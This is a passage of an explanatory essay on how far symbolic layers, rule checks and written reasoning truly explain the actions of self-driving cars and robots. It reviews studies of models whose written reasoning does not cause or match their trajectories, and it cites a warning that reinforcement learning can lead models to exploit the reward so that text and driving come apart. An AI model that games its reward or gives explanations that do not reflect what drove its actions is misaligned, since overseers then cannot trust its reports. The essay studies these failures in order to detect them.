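A checking layer explains less. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes monitors that compare a neural planner's trajectory with the predicted motion of other road users and hand control to a fallback controller if the trajectory looks dangerous. The Legislated Planner also acts as a check, comparing driving with traffic rules. Suppose a neural planner proposes to overtake a cyclist, and the check blocks the manoeuvre because the gap would be 0.9 metres and the minimum is 1.5. Changing the gap to 2 metres would lift the block, so the explanation of the block is faithful. But it doesn't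 explain why the planner proposed to overtake.

When the check permits an action, it shows only that no rule forbade it. If an engineer changed a shop sign in the image but kept every checked fact the same, the planner might propose following the cyclist instead of overtaking. Both proposals could pass the check, so the car's behaviour would change while the symbols stayed the same. A check explains more of the final action when it rules out more alternatives.

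A narrating layer may be wrong about both the proposal and the block. It might cite oncoming traffic when the check had blocked the manoeuvre because of the cyclist. Explicit rules do not prevent this, because a program can use clear rules to describe an action it had no part in choosing.

### Six driving rules and a separate head

Some systems are hard to classify, such as the Rule-Aligned Diffusion Planner in *Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, 2026). This self-driving planner outputs a trajectory and six numbers, one for the pressure that each of six driving rules exerts on the trajectory. The rules concern collisions, lane boundaries, speed limits, physical feasibility, comfort and progress along the route. They are explicit, but they shaped the planner only during training.

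The planner is a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a trajectory step by step. Its predecessor, Diffusion Planner, had learned by imitating expert drivers. Ye and colleagues expressed each rule as a cost, a number that grows as a trajectory breaks the rule. For speeding, it is roughly the square of the excess speed in metres per second, averaged over the trajectory, and practically zero below the limit. They then trained the planner further to reduce

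L = L_imitation + 0.004 × Σ wᵢ J̃ᵢ

where J̃ᵢ is the rescaled cost of rule i. The weights wᵢ range from 0.5 for physical feasibility to 2.5 for collisions. After training, the planner produces trajectories without consulting the rules.

To calculate a rule's pressure, Ye and colleagues take the finished trajectory and ask how steeply the rule's cost would change if the trajectory shifted slightly. For trajectory X and scene S, the formulas are

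gᵢ = √( (1/D) ‖∇_X Jᵢ(X, S)‖² )

Aᵢ = log( 1 + gᵢ / (κᵢ + ε) )

The gradient ∇_X Jᵢ is a list of slopes, one for each of the D numbers that make up the trajectory, and gᵢ is their root mean square. The constant κᵢ puts the six rules on a comparable scale, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the logarithm dampens extreme values. Because this calculation is slow, a small separate network called the head learns to estimate Aᵢ from the trajectory, the scene and the planner's internal values. The head does not alter the trajectory.

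The rules improved the driving in some tests. On test14-hard, a set of difficult simulated scenes in which other vehicles react to the car, the overall score rose from 68.94 to 70.62. It also rose on randomly chosen scenes, from 82.82 to 84.48, but fell on val14, from 82.70 to 81.37, because the car made less progress. The collision-avoidance score improved on all three sets, with the largest gain on test14-hard, from 86.95 to 92.10. Most of the overall gain on test14-hard seems to come from the rules themselves, as the same extra training without them reached only 69.20. But when the other vehicles replayed recorded movements instead of reacting, the overall score on the difficult scenes fell from 75.01 to 74.80.

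Training the planner with and without the rules is an intervention, and it supports the claim that the rules changed how the car drives on average. But it doesn't show which rule caused a particular swerve. To test whether the collision rule did, one could retrain the planner without that rule and see whether the car still swerves in the same scene.

The six pressures cannot replace such an experiment. Editing the head's output would not change the trajectory, so the head is a narrating layer. Even a perfect head would only reproduce the formula, which contains the trajectory and the scene but no part of the planner, so every gᵢ would be the same if a person had drawn that trajectory by hand.

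The pressure can also be lowest where a rule has worked best. Suppose the planner has learned from the speed rule to drive at 13 metres per second where the limit is 14. The cost is then almost flat, and gᵢ is close to zero, even though the rule may be why the car drives at that speed. A large gᵢ means the trajectory still breaks the rule or comes close to breaking it.

The head is also an imperfect copy of the formula, identifying the same rule as strongest in 71% to 72% of frames, depending on the set of scenes.

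Ye and colleagues then tested whether higher pressure precedes higher risk. They compared the collision pressure at each moment with the risk over the next two seconds, and the other pressures with the risk over the next eight seconds. The average rank correlation within a scenario between the head's pressures and the later risks was 0.207 on val14, 0.177 on the random scenes and 0.192 on test14-hard, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. On val14, the correlation was 0.316 for lack of progress, 0.297 for speeding and only 0.160 for collisions. Shuffling the moments within each scenario brought the correlations close to zero. Collisions followed the tenth of moments with the highest collision pressure about 1.6 times as often as they followed the average moment.

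The pressures contain a little information about danger ahead. The test cannot show that a rule caused the trajectory, because a good collision alarm would pass it even in a car with a completely different planner. Ye and colleagues leave validation by intervention to future work.

### The written reasoning of driving models

Some VLAs write text before they act, which helps against these pressures because the text can influence the trajectory. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) presents Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model, as a way to explain decisions and audit safety. The model might write that the car should nudge left to keep clear of some construction cones, and it outputs 64 points for the car's path over the next 6.4 seconds. A vision-language model writes the sentence, and a second network generates the path from the first model's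 computations. These include information from the camera images, so the images can affect the path independently of the sentence.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained driving models with and without such reasoning text. Leaving out the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, whereas leaving out navigation data and the car's own motion lowered them a lot. The paper proposed that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. But its experiments compared separately trained models and did not test how changing one model's written reasoning would affect what it did next.

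In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models. They kept the scene fixed and edited the reasoning in five ways: deleting it, replacing it with meaningless filler, inserting a decision from another scene, having a language model rewrite the decision as a different one, and negating it with a template. Any change of wording can move the trajectory a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average effect of each edit as a percentage of that movement.

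| Model | Deleted | Filler | From another scene | Rewritten | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to the absence of proper text than to a change in its meaning, though ORION drove through different scenes from the other models. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern, so the content of its reasoning has some causal effect. Yu and colleagues report that another study, VLADriveBench, reached a similar conclusion in a driving simulator, where Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shaped its actions but ORION's did not.

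Manalu and colleagues consider even the effect on Alpamayo 1.5 weak. The percentages don't establish that, because blanking every camera is a drastic change to compare against, and a car that nudges right instead of left still ends up in nearly the same place. More importantly, the researchers measured how far the trajectory moved but not whether it moved as the new text implied, and a faithful explanation requires both.

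They did compare the direction in the original text with the direction of the path. When Alpamayo 1.5's text gave left or right as the direction, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. For AutoVLA, the two matched in 66 of 74 scenes. Part of this gap may come from the measure. A car that nudges left within a lane that bends right will still end up further to the right, and Yu and colleagues found that automatic checks detect mismatches better when they have the path relative to the lane. Full turns are much easier to score than nudges, and AutoVLA's left and right paths ended several metres apart in another set of scenes, which suggests that many of them were turns.

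AutoVLA also shows why agreement between the text and the path is not enough to establish that the text caused the path. The two nearly always agree, but replacing the decision in the text hardly changes the path. Most likely, the driving instruction and images in AutoVLA's input determine both the text and the path.

In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues removed objects, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images after those objects had appeared as reasons in a model's output. The missing objects no longer appeared in the models' new reasoning, so the text changes with the scene. But the new path did not always match the new manoeuvre.

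*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) reports similar mismatches in ten models tested on recordings of roadworks, accidents, bad weather and other rare events. In 50% to 97% of the scenarios, depending on the model, the planned path left out or contradicted at least one action stated in the text. Alpamayo 2, the best planner of the ten, was fully consistent in only 14%. This is a strict standard, because all four of the steering and acceleration actions compared have to match. On average, 56% of Alpamayo 2's did. Wagner and colleagues also removed the reasoning or garbled it into nonsense, and found that planning depended on it only weakly.

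Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 responded appropriately in its text in 16.9% of cases and in its path in 15.4%, but it did both in the same scene in only 4.6%. The team's own model, trained for consistent reasoning, did both in 7.6%, a difference of only two scenes (five against three). The artificial images were also unlike anything in the models' training data.

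Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory rationales, and its trajectory stayed the same. They tested this in only one scene. They also found almost no correlation across 13 models between answering questions about causes correctly and planning accurately. That result compares different models, so it cannot show whether any one model's text affects its driving.

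Training may explain part of the problem. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that reinforcement learning can lead models to exploit the reward in ways that disconnect their text from their driving. When Foutter and colleagues compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples, the driving often improved even where the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), by contrast, describes reinforcement learning as the step that makes reasoning consistent with driving. The results of Manalu and colleagues partly support that claim. Alpamayo 1.5, which had this training, reacted much more consistently to changes in meaning than the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested, which did not have it.

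Robots that handle objects show a mixed pattern too. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) corrupted the written reasoning of one such robot's control network. According to the summary in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), the actions depended on which objects the text named, but not on the order of the steps or on spatial terms. An explanation such as "I will pick up the cup to the left of the plate" might then be faithful about the cup but not about where it was.

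Developers can also give the text more control. *Do What You Say* (2025) checks, while the robot is running, whether its actions match its written plan. Wagner and colleagues went further, discarding the model's own path and calculating a new one from the steering and acceleration stated in the text, using a simple model of how a car moves. This typically improved the planning, since the text was usually right when the two disagreed. It also turns the text into a deciding layer, because the images can then affect the path only through the stated actions. The reasons given in the text may still not be what caused those actions. If the text reads "slow down because of the cyclist", the car will slow down, but something other than the cyclist may have led the network to write "slow down".

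### Using a reason with a known error rate

Defenders of written reasoning can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to be useful. A fuel gauge doesn't power the engine, but drivers rely on it because they know roughly how wrong it can be. If engineers measured how often a car's stated reasons were wrong, people could use those reasons in the same way.

Yu and colleagues took some of these measurements for Alpamayo 1.5. They collected 150 pairs of text and trajectory from simulated drives and judged each text before looking at its trajectory. In 50 pairs the text was unreliable, mostly because it described something that the images did not support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 did not match their trajectories. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore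 a useful warning sign, although checking for mismatches would have missed two of the nine unsafe trajectories.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed the sensor data of Alpamayo-R1 and found another warning sign, a change in the stated reason. When the reason changed, the trajectory deviated by 21.8 metres, 5.3 times as much as when the reason stayed the same. A severe disturbance could easily change the text and the trajectory separately, but a changed reason would still work as an alarm.

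An overall error rate can be misleading, though. Yu and colleagues found that 61 of 75 texts about keeping to a lane were reliable, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes were. They also chose their scenes for variety, so the average does not apply to ordinary driving.

The error rate also has to suit the purpose of the explanation. A passenger who wants to know whether the car is about to change lanes only needs the text to match the trajectory. An engineer who wants to stop a car from braking unnecessarily needs to know whether the stated reason caused the braking. If the text cites a pedestrian who wasn't there, she might spend weeks improving the pedestrian detector, and the car will keep braking if the real cause was a shadow. To find out how often the stated reason isn't the cause, she would have to change the stated reasons in similar scenes and measure how often the braking changes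 with them.

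## Do the symbols mean what their names say?

An explanation can be faithful to the robot's reasoning and still be false. For example, the kitchen robot might take an empty mug to the sink because the mug's dark glaze makes it look full. The third premise of the argument for a symbolic layer rules this out by requiring that the symbols have the meanings their names suggest and are true of the scene.

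The premise can fail in three ways. The network may label a scene incorrectly. It may have learned to use a symbol for something other than what the name describes, even though its decisions are correct (a reasoning shortcut). Or the number attached to a symbol may carry information that the name doesn't express (concept leakage).

### How certain is the plan for the screw?

The plan for fastening the screw depends on five uncertain facts from the vision-language model: the screw (0.93), its M3 thread (0.70), the threaded hole (0.88), the screwdriver (0.91) and its Phillips type (0.82). If errors in these facts are independent, the probability that all five are true is their product:

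0.93 × 0.70 × 0.88 × 0.91 × 0.82 ≈ 0.43

Each of the five facts is probably true, but at least one is probably false. The operator can't learn this from the robot's usual explanation, which would read the same if all five were certain.

The derivation does help an engineer decide what to check. If she measures the thread and confirms that it is M3, the probability rises from 0.43 to 0.61. Confirming that screw_12 is a screw would raise it only to 0.46.

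This calculation assumes that the confidences are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the readings with a confidence of 0.70 are correct. To test this, the engineer could collect 1,000 screws that the model classified as M3 with a confidence near 0.70 and measure them with a thread gauge. If only 500 are M3, the model is overconfident, and the 0.43 is too high. The result would apply only to similar conditions, because a model that is well calibrated under the factory's usual lamps may be badly calibrated under new ones.

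Even if each fact's probability were perfectly calibrated, that would not justify multiplying the probabilities. As Marra and colleagues note, the probability that two events both occur is the product of their probabilities only if the events are independent. Independence is doubtful here because one model judged all five facts, probably from the same few images. Glare that hides the screw's thread may also hide the tip of the screwdriver. When errors tend to occur together, the product underestimates the probability that the whole plan is correct.

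The facts also overlap. A Phillips screwdriver is always a screwdriver, so if the 0.82 already includes the chance that tool_1 is not a screwdriver, multiplying by 0.91 counts that doubt twice. The same applies to the M3 thread and the screw. Without the double counting, the product is 0.70 × 0.88 × 0.82, or about 0.51.

If the engineer knows nothing about how the errors are related, she can only give a range. The probability can't exceed 0.70, the confidence in the weakest fact. It can't be lower than 0.24, because the five chances of error add up to 0.76. Marra and colleagues stress that independence is a modelling choice, and that neurosymbolic programs can represent shared causes such as glare. But somebody has to identify those causes and estimate how often they occur.

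### A robot arm that has to obey the law

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, tested the Legislated Planner, a checking layer from the technology company Cognizant. They used a simulated robot arm and laws they had written for the purpose. The simulator recorded which facts were true, so they could measure how much harm false facts did.

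The arm pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid to the opposite side. The centre cell is forbidden. A yellow sign means the robot must first take the cube to a check-in cell. If the cube gets there without entering the centre, the sign turns green and the centre is now allowed. If the cube has already been in the centre, the sign turns red and the robot must stop.

The robot plans each push as follows:

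1. The planner proposes many sequences of up to three pushes.
2. A world model, a neural network that predicts the effects of actions, works out how the scene would change after each push. Its prediction is a list of internal values.
3. Probes, which are small models trained to read particular facts from those values, estimate the cube's position and the colour of the sign.
4. The software turns these estimates into predicates such as in_cell(4), where 4 is the centre cell, and a logic program works out what the robot must, may and must not do.
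5. The planner discards every push that it predicts would be illegal, carries out the first push of the best remaining sequence, and starts again.

The logic program uses defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with obligations and permissions, and "defeasible" means that a stronger rule can override a weaker one. For example, the permission from a green sign overrides the weaker ban on the centre cell. The logic can also express what to do after a violation. One law requires the cube to stay out of the centre and to leave if it is there anyway.

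Over 400 runs, a planner without laws almost always reached the goal but usually broke the law on the way. The Legislated Planner kept every part of the cube out of illegal cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the planner without laws. It reached the goal in 66.2% of runs. The sign clearly affected its choices. When the centre was forbidden, the robot moved the cube there in 7.4% of the decisions where it could have, compared with 53.5% when the centre was permitted.

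Most of the remaining violations came from false facts about the cube's position. When Waldner and colleagues gave the planner the cube's true position from the simulator, it obeyed the law in 93% of runs. The estimated position after a push was wrong by 3.1 centimetres on average, and in the worst 1% of pushes by at least 19 centimetres, which is more than the width of a cell. The planner could therefore approve a push as legal even though the cube would end up in the forbidden cell.

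False facts also produced obligations that did not apply. The obligation to leave the centre cell arose 129 times, and in 68 of these cases the cube was not in the centre. The derivation was valid each time, but in those 68 cases it started from a false fact.

A safety margin of 0.04 metres, which made the planner treat the cube as slightly larger than it was, helped a great deal. The planner then obeyed the law in 88.7% of runs and reached the goal more often. However, the margin also makes in_cell(4) true of some cubes that are only near the centre cell, so the robot's explanation may cite the ban when the cube would have stayed outside.

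The software logs each verdict with the rule and the facts behind it. Cognizant AI Lab's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026) presents this log as a way to trace a failure to perception, legal reasoning or the planner. The researchers could trace failures this way because they could check the log against the simulator's record of where the cube really was. On a real robot, stored images or a second sensor would have to replace that record.

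Even with perfect perception, "in the centre cell" could mean different things. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under different definitions. The robot respected the ban in 94.8% of runs if a violation requires the cube's midpoint to cross into the cell, but in only 65.5% if any part of the cube counts. The figure is 97.8% if only the midpoint's resting positions count. The wording of the ban doesn't settle which definition is right, so an engineer had to choose one. An explanation that uses the predicate is clear only to someone who knows which definition the engineer chose.

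### Twenty-seven ways to stop correctly

In that experiment, somebody at least wrote the definition down, but when a network learns a symbol only from the decisions it leads to, the only definition is whatever the network has learned.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network takes the camera image and outputs two symbols, "red light" and "pedestrian", and a fixed rule turns these into a decision to stop or go. The training data consist of images with the correct decision, but without labels for the red lights and pedestrians, because such labels are expensive. Training adjusts the network until the decisions are right.

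A situation can involve a red light, a pedestrian, both, or neither. Suppose the network always gives the same pair of symbols for the same situation. It can assign any of four pairs to each of the four situations, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps from the truth to the symbols.

To give every decision correctly, a map must assign "neither" to the situation with neither, since any other pair would stop the car. It must assign each of the other three situations a pair that stops the car, and any of the three such pairs will do. That leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which one is the intended map and 26 are reasoning shortcuts. The table shows the intended map and three of the shortcuts.

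| True situation | Intended map | Swapped | Everything is a red light | Everything is both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light | both |
| pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light | both |
| both | both | both | red light | both |

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) gives a general formula for counting such maps. If M combinations of facts lead to the same decision and the training data cover all combinations, those M combinations multiply the number of maps by Mᴹ. Here, three combinations lead to "stop" and one to "go", which gives 3³ × 1¹ = 27 maps. Six combinations with the same decision would contribute a factor of 6⁶ = 46,656. A task has none of these shortcuts if every combination leads to a different decision, but cars have only a few actions for a huge variety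 of scenes.

More data of the same kind would not reduce the count, which is already calculated for training images that include all four situations and have correct decision labels. Less varied data allow more maps. If no training image shows a red light and a pedestrian together, the network can assign any of the four pairs to that situation, and the count rises to 36.

Testing the car's decisions can't reveal the problem either, since all 27 maps lead to the same decisions. A car with the swapped map stops for a pedestrian, but its explanation gives a red light as the reason. The stop is correct and the explanation is readable and faithful, but there was no red light. A network with ordinary perception problems makes mistakes in some scenes, whereas this one applies the wrong name every time, possibly with high confidence.

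### The same symbols in an ambulance

Calling a pedestrian a red light may not matter to a passenger as long as the car stops, but it becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the symbols. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ambulance that may cross a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. With the swapped map, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian when a pedestrian is on the road, so the new rule allows the ambulance to drive on.

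Not every shortcut is this dangerous. An ambulance with the "everything is both" map would wait at every red light, so it would lose time in an emergency but wouldn't hit anyone. Of the 26 shortcuts, 15 would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one of the four situations. The chance that a trained network is dangerous isn't necessarily 15 in 26, because training doesn't pick maps at random.

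Formal verification has the same problem. An engineer may prove that the car always stops when the predicate "pedestrian" is true. The proof is correct, but it applies to the symbol, and in a car with the swapped map, "pedestrian" is true when there is a red light. Marra and colleagues therefore make such guarantees conditional on the symbols meaning what they are meant to in the specification.

### Ruling out the wrong maps

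Engineers can remove shortcuts by restricting what the network can learn or by giving it more information. The table shows how many of the 27 maps remain after various additions to training.

| Addition to the stop-or-go labels | Maps left |
|---|---|
| none | 27 |
| labels for both facts where there is only a pedestrian | 9 |
| the same labels also where there is only a red light | 3 |
| the same labels in all situations | 1 |
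| training on the ambulance's rule as well | 4 |
| each symbol depends on one true fact, but either one | 2 |
| each symbol depends only on its own true fact | 1 |

The method in the last row takes the least work because it needs no labels for the individual facts. It lets "red light" depend only on whether there is a red light, and "pedestrian" only on whether there is a pedestrian. With neither present, the car must go, so both symbols must be false. Since each symbol depends only on its own fact, it must be false whenever that fact is absent. When there is only a red light, the pedestrian symbol is therefore false, and the car can stop only if the red-light symbol is true. By the same reasoning, the pedestrian symbol must be true when there is a pedestrian, which leaves only the intended map. If engineers require each symbol to depend on a single fact but don't specify which one, the swapped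 map also remains possible.

To do this, engineers process different objects separately, for example by giving one network only the parts of the image that contain traffic lights and another only the parts that contain people. But someone or something has to find the lights and people first. Marconato and colleagues note that hand-drawn boxes around objects are seldom available for driving images and that automatic detectors introduce errors. Separate processing therefore works best where another system has already solved much of the grounding problem.

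Labelling the facts directly is the most obvious remedy, but it can require labels for every combination of facts, and 20 yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes that engineers label only a few typical examples of each concept, and that the network classify new images by their similarity to these examples. According to Marconato and colleagues, this can reduce shortcuts as much as full labelling does, but only if the examples of each concept form a clearly separate group in the network's internal values.

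Training on a second task can also help. In the ambulance example, if the network must decide correctly under both the ordinary rule and the emergency rule, only four maps remain, assuming that it recognises emergencies correctly. The pedestrian symbol is always correct in all four. The red-light symbol may still be wrong when a pedestrian is present, because the light then makes no difference to the decision under either rule.

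Results on real driving images are less encouraging. BDD-OIA is a set of dashcam images used to test such systems, and networks trained on it can reach high accuracy while confusing pedestrians with red lights. Marconato and colleagues compared published results for ten remedies. Labels for the facts and labelled examples each prevented all shortcuts in tests with handwritten digits and in two sets of tests with simple shapes and objects. Researchers had tested only four of the ten remedies on BDD-OIA, including these two, and none of the four prevented all shortcuts there. The comparison records only whether a remedy prevented all shortcuts, so one that removed most of them would count as a failure.

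Engineers can also estimate the risk before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) includes a tool that turns a task into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the maps that give correct decisions. The tool then counts these solutions, and if there is more than one, the task allows shortcuts. But *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that counting shortcuts exactly is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. For larger tasks, engineers have to accept an approximate count.

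### Admitting that a symbol is ambiguous

When engineers can't remove the shortcuts, they can at least make the network less confident about unreliable symbols. BEARS, a method from 2024, trains several networks to make correct decisions while favoring a different map for each. One network may report pedestrians as red lights, and another may report red lights as pedestrians. They will agree about green lights if the task allows only one way to identify them. The average of their outputs is then confident about green lights and uncertain about pedestrians and red lights.

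Such an average can still give the right decision. Suppose there is a pedestrian, and half of the networks predict only a pedestrian while the other half predict only a red light. Every network stops the car, so the average does too. A single network that gives each symbol its own independent probability can't represent this. It would have to output 0.5 for each symbol, which implies a 25% chance that neither is present and that the car may go. The independence assumption was already questionable for the screw, and here it prevents the network from representing its uncertainty accurately.

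Marconato and colleagues report that BEARS made networks much better at indicating which concepts they had confused, and that five to ten networks were enough. A newer method, NeSyDM (2026), needs only one network and matched or improved on BEARS in calibration and in recognising concepts in unfamiliar data. Neither method identifies the correct map, but the engineer can use the uncertainty to decide which examples to pay to label. BEARS needed fewer labels than choosing examples by an ordinary network's confidence.

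All this applies mainly to networks that learn their symbols by training on the final decisions. The robot with the screw uses a vision-language model that learned from images and text before anyone wrote the rules about screws, so the rules could not distort its concept of a screw. Marconato and colleagues think such training probably has some of the same effect as labelling concepts, but they cite findings that these models still fail to recognise some basic visual concepts.

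### One concept name, two scores

Even a symbol that is true in every scene can mislead if the decision depends on its exact numerical value. This can happen in a concept bottleneck such as CW-Net's, a layer of human-named values through which all information used in the decision must pass.

Suppose a self-driving car has one network that scores concepts such as "stopped vehicle ahead" and a second that learns to choose an action from those scores. In one scene, the concept scores 0.97 for a delivery van parked with its hazard lights on. In another, it scores 0.83 for a car queuing at a traffic light. The concept is true in both scenes, but the self-driving car overtakes the van and waits behind the other car.

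The scores differ because of how the two networks trained together. Knowing whether a stopped vehicle will move again soon is useful, but no concept has that name. The first network can pass on this information by giving slightly higher scores to vehicles with hazard lights, and the second can learn to overtake above 0.9 and wait below it. The car explains its decision in both scenes as "stopped vehicle ahead", so the concept names don't tell a passenger why it overtook one vehicle and not the other.

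The score no longer works as a probability either. A higher score should mean only that the network is surer that a vehicle has stopped, but here a score of 0.97 also means that the vehicle's hazard lights are on. Marra and colleagues warn that a network can process probabilities in ways inconsistent with their meaning, even if its output is restricted to values between 0 and 1.

Engineers can detect the leak by applying the intervention test from the study of faithfulness to the name and the number separately. Raising the score from 0.83 to 0.97 makes the car overtake, so the number causes the decision. But "stopped vehicle ahead" was true before and after the change, so the name alone can't explain the decision. Engineers can also search for leaks by training a separate model to predict from the concept scores whether the hazard lights are on. If the model is much more accurate with the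 exact scores than with scores rounded to true or false, the exact scores carry extra information about the lights.

Rounding every score before the decision prevents this leak. The car then has to treat the van and the queue alike unless engineers add a concept for hazard lights, which would also improve the explanation. However, the decision network can no longer make the car drive more cautiously when the perception network's scores are uncertain. Rounding also doesn't stop the networks from using a whole concept to represent something else. In a city without trams, "tram ahead" could become a code for hazard lights, although this would be easier to notice because there would plainly be no tram.

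### Inspecting the network itself

These problems all arise before the symbolic layer runs, so engineers have to look inside the neural network to find their causes. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) did this for two driving models, GTRS and iPAD, that score possible trajectories and choose the best one. GTRS gives separate scores for things like avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and making progress.

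Because a single internal value may respond to several unrelated things, Motzkus and Bernhard trained a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a list of internal values x as a combination of features:

x ≈ Dz

Each column of D is a feature, a pattern of internal values, and each number in z measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present. Training keeps the difference between x and Dz small while allowing only a limited number of features to be active at once. The main driving experiment used 256 features, with at most 64 active for any trajectory.

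The features have no names at first. To find out what a feature responds to, Motzkus and Bernhard looked at the scenes that activated it most strongly, grouped it with features that behaved similarly, and mapped which parts of the camera image contributed to it. Some features responded to cars ahead, and others to intersections or straight roads. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that the maps can be misleading, for example when a feature responds to the lighting or the layout of a whole scene.

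Motzkus and Bernhard then traced how the features affected the scores and found that the "car ahead" features influenced every score in GTRS, including the one for obeying traffic lights. They suggest this is because a car close in front often means there is an intersection or a traffic light. If a symbolic layer used this score to ground a predicate such as obeys_traffic_light, the derivation would not show the car ahead's influence. The predicate might be right most of the time, but it would be worth testing on roads where cars stop for other reasons.

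To check that features affect the driving, Motzkus and Bernhard switched off three that seemed harmful. The overall driving score, which has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972, and the score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875. But the car drove more cautiously, and its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538.

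Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three features for their influence on the scores and did not establish what the features represent. The experiment therefore shows that the features matter, but doesn't explain why the car had driven badly. The autoencoder also changes the model it is supposed to explain. Just inserting it lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.496, because it can't reproduce the internal values perfectly.

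The method can also reveal inputs a model does not use. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the image from iPAD's rear camera, none of the features changed. An explanation of this car's decisions that mentioned a vehicle approaching from behind would therefore be suspect, even if it sounded sensible.

Motzkus and Bernhard consider it generally infeasible to build a complete vocabulary for the network by naming every feature, because many features have no clear meaning. Increasing the number of features to 1,024 improved the driving score to 0.552, but information about the car's own speed, acceleration and direction was spread over more features and was harder to read.

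## Do the explanations help the people who read them?

The fourth premise of the argument for a symbolic layer is that people who read the derivation understand the robot better and act better as a result. Even if a derivation is readable, faithful and true, an operator may read it and still approve a bad screw. Researchers test the premise with participants, and the results depend heavily on what they measure.

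### Five outcomes

Suppose the operator watches the robot fasten screws and approves or stops each tightening. An explanation could affect any of the outcomes in the table. Studies often treat one of these outcomes as evidence of another.

| Outcome | Meaning | Typical measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | she finds the explanation clear or complete | a rating, or a choice between two explanations |
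| Trust | she believes the robot is competent | a rating, for example from 0 to 100 |
| Understanding | she knows what the robot's decisions depend on | questions about the robot's abilities and the facts it uses |
| Prediction | she can tell what the robot will do next | the share of next actions she names correctly |
| Appropriate reliance | she approves correct proposals and stops wrong ones | the share of each, counted separately |

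Tests of understanding and tests of prediction both measure the operator's mental model of the robot. Measuring appropriate reliance takes two numbers, one for over-reliance and one for under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An operator who approves every tightening the robot proposes shows no under-reliance, even though she accepts all the wrong ones.

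Researchers measure trust far more often than reliance, probably because they can measure trust with a questionnaire. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 papers that measured trust and two that measured reliance. It defines reliance as willingness to hand control to the machine, and people can be willing to do that whether the machine is right or wrong.

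Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But people should trust an unreliable robot less once they learn how it works, so a higher trust rating isn't always an improvement.

People's ratings can also differ from their behaviour. *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) measured trust by how participants behaved while supervising a robot and doing a second task. An explanation affected their trust at first, but after several trials they trusted the robot equally with and without one. Their survey answers did not show these changes. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) started from the idea that people correct robots they distrust. Its results suggested that people may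 instead expect a lot of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a clumsy one more time.

It therefore helps to ask about each outcome separately. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), participants watched ten-second videos of a robot and said what it would do next, how sure they were and how much they would trust it around people. From such answers, researchers can identify people who are confident but wrong about the robot's next move.

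### More trust and fewer errors caught

Suppose the screw-fastening robot proposes tightening 100 screws, and 80 of the proposals are correct while 20 would damage the thread. The operator first works without explanations. Then the robot adds one to every proposal, such as "Both threads are M3". The explanation reads the same when the vision-language model has misjudged the screw.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
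|---|---|---|
| Her trust in the robot, out of 100 | 60 | 75 |
| Correct proposals she approves, out of 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong proposals she stops, out of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Her correct decisions, out of 100 | 76 | 76 |

She trusts the robot more and makes as many correct decisions as before, but she now misses 16 wrong proposals instead of 8. If an unnecessary stop wastes a minute and a damaged thread ruins the part, the explanations have made things worse. Researchers who measured only trust would conclude that the explanations helped, and if they measured only overall accuracy, they would find no effect.

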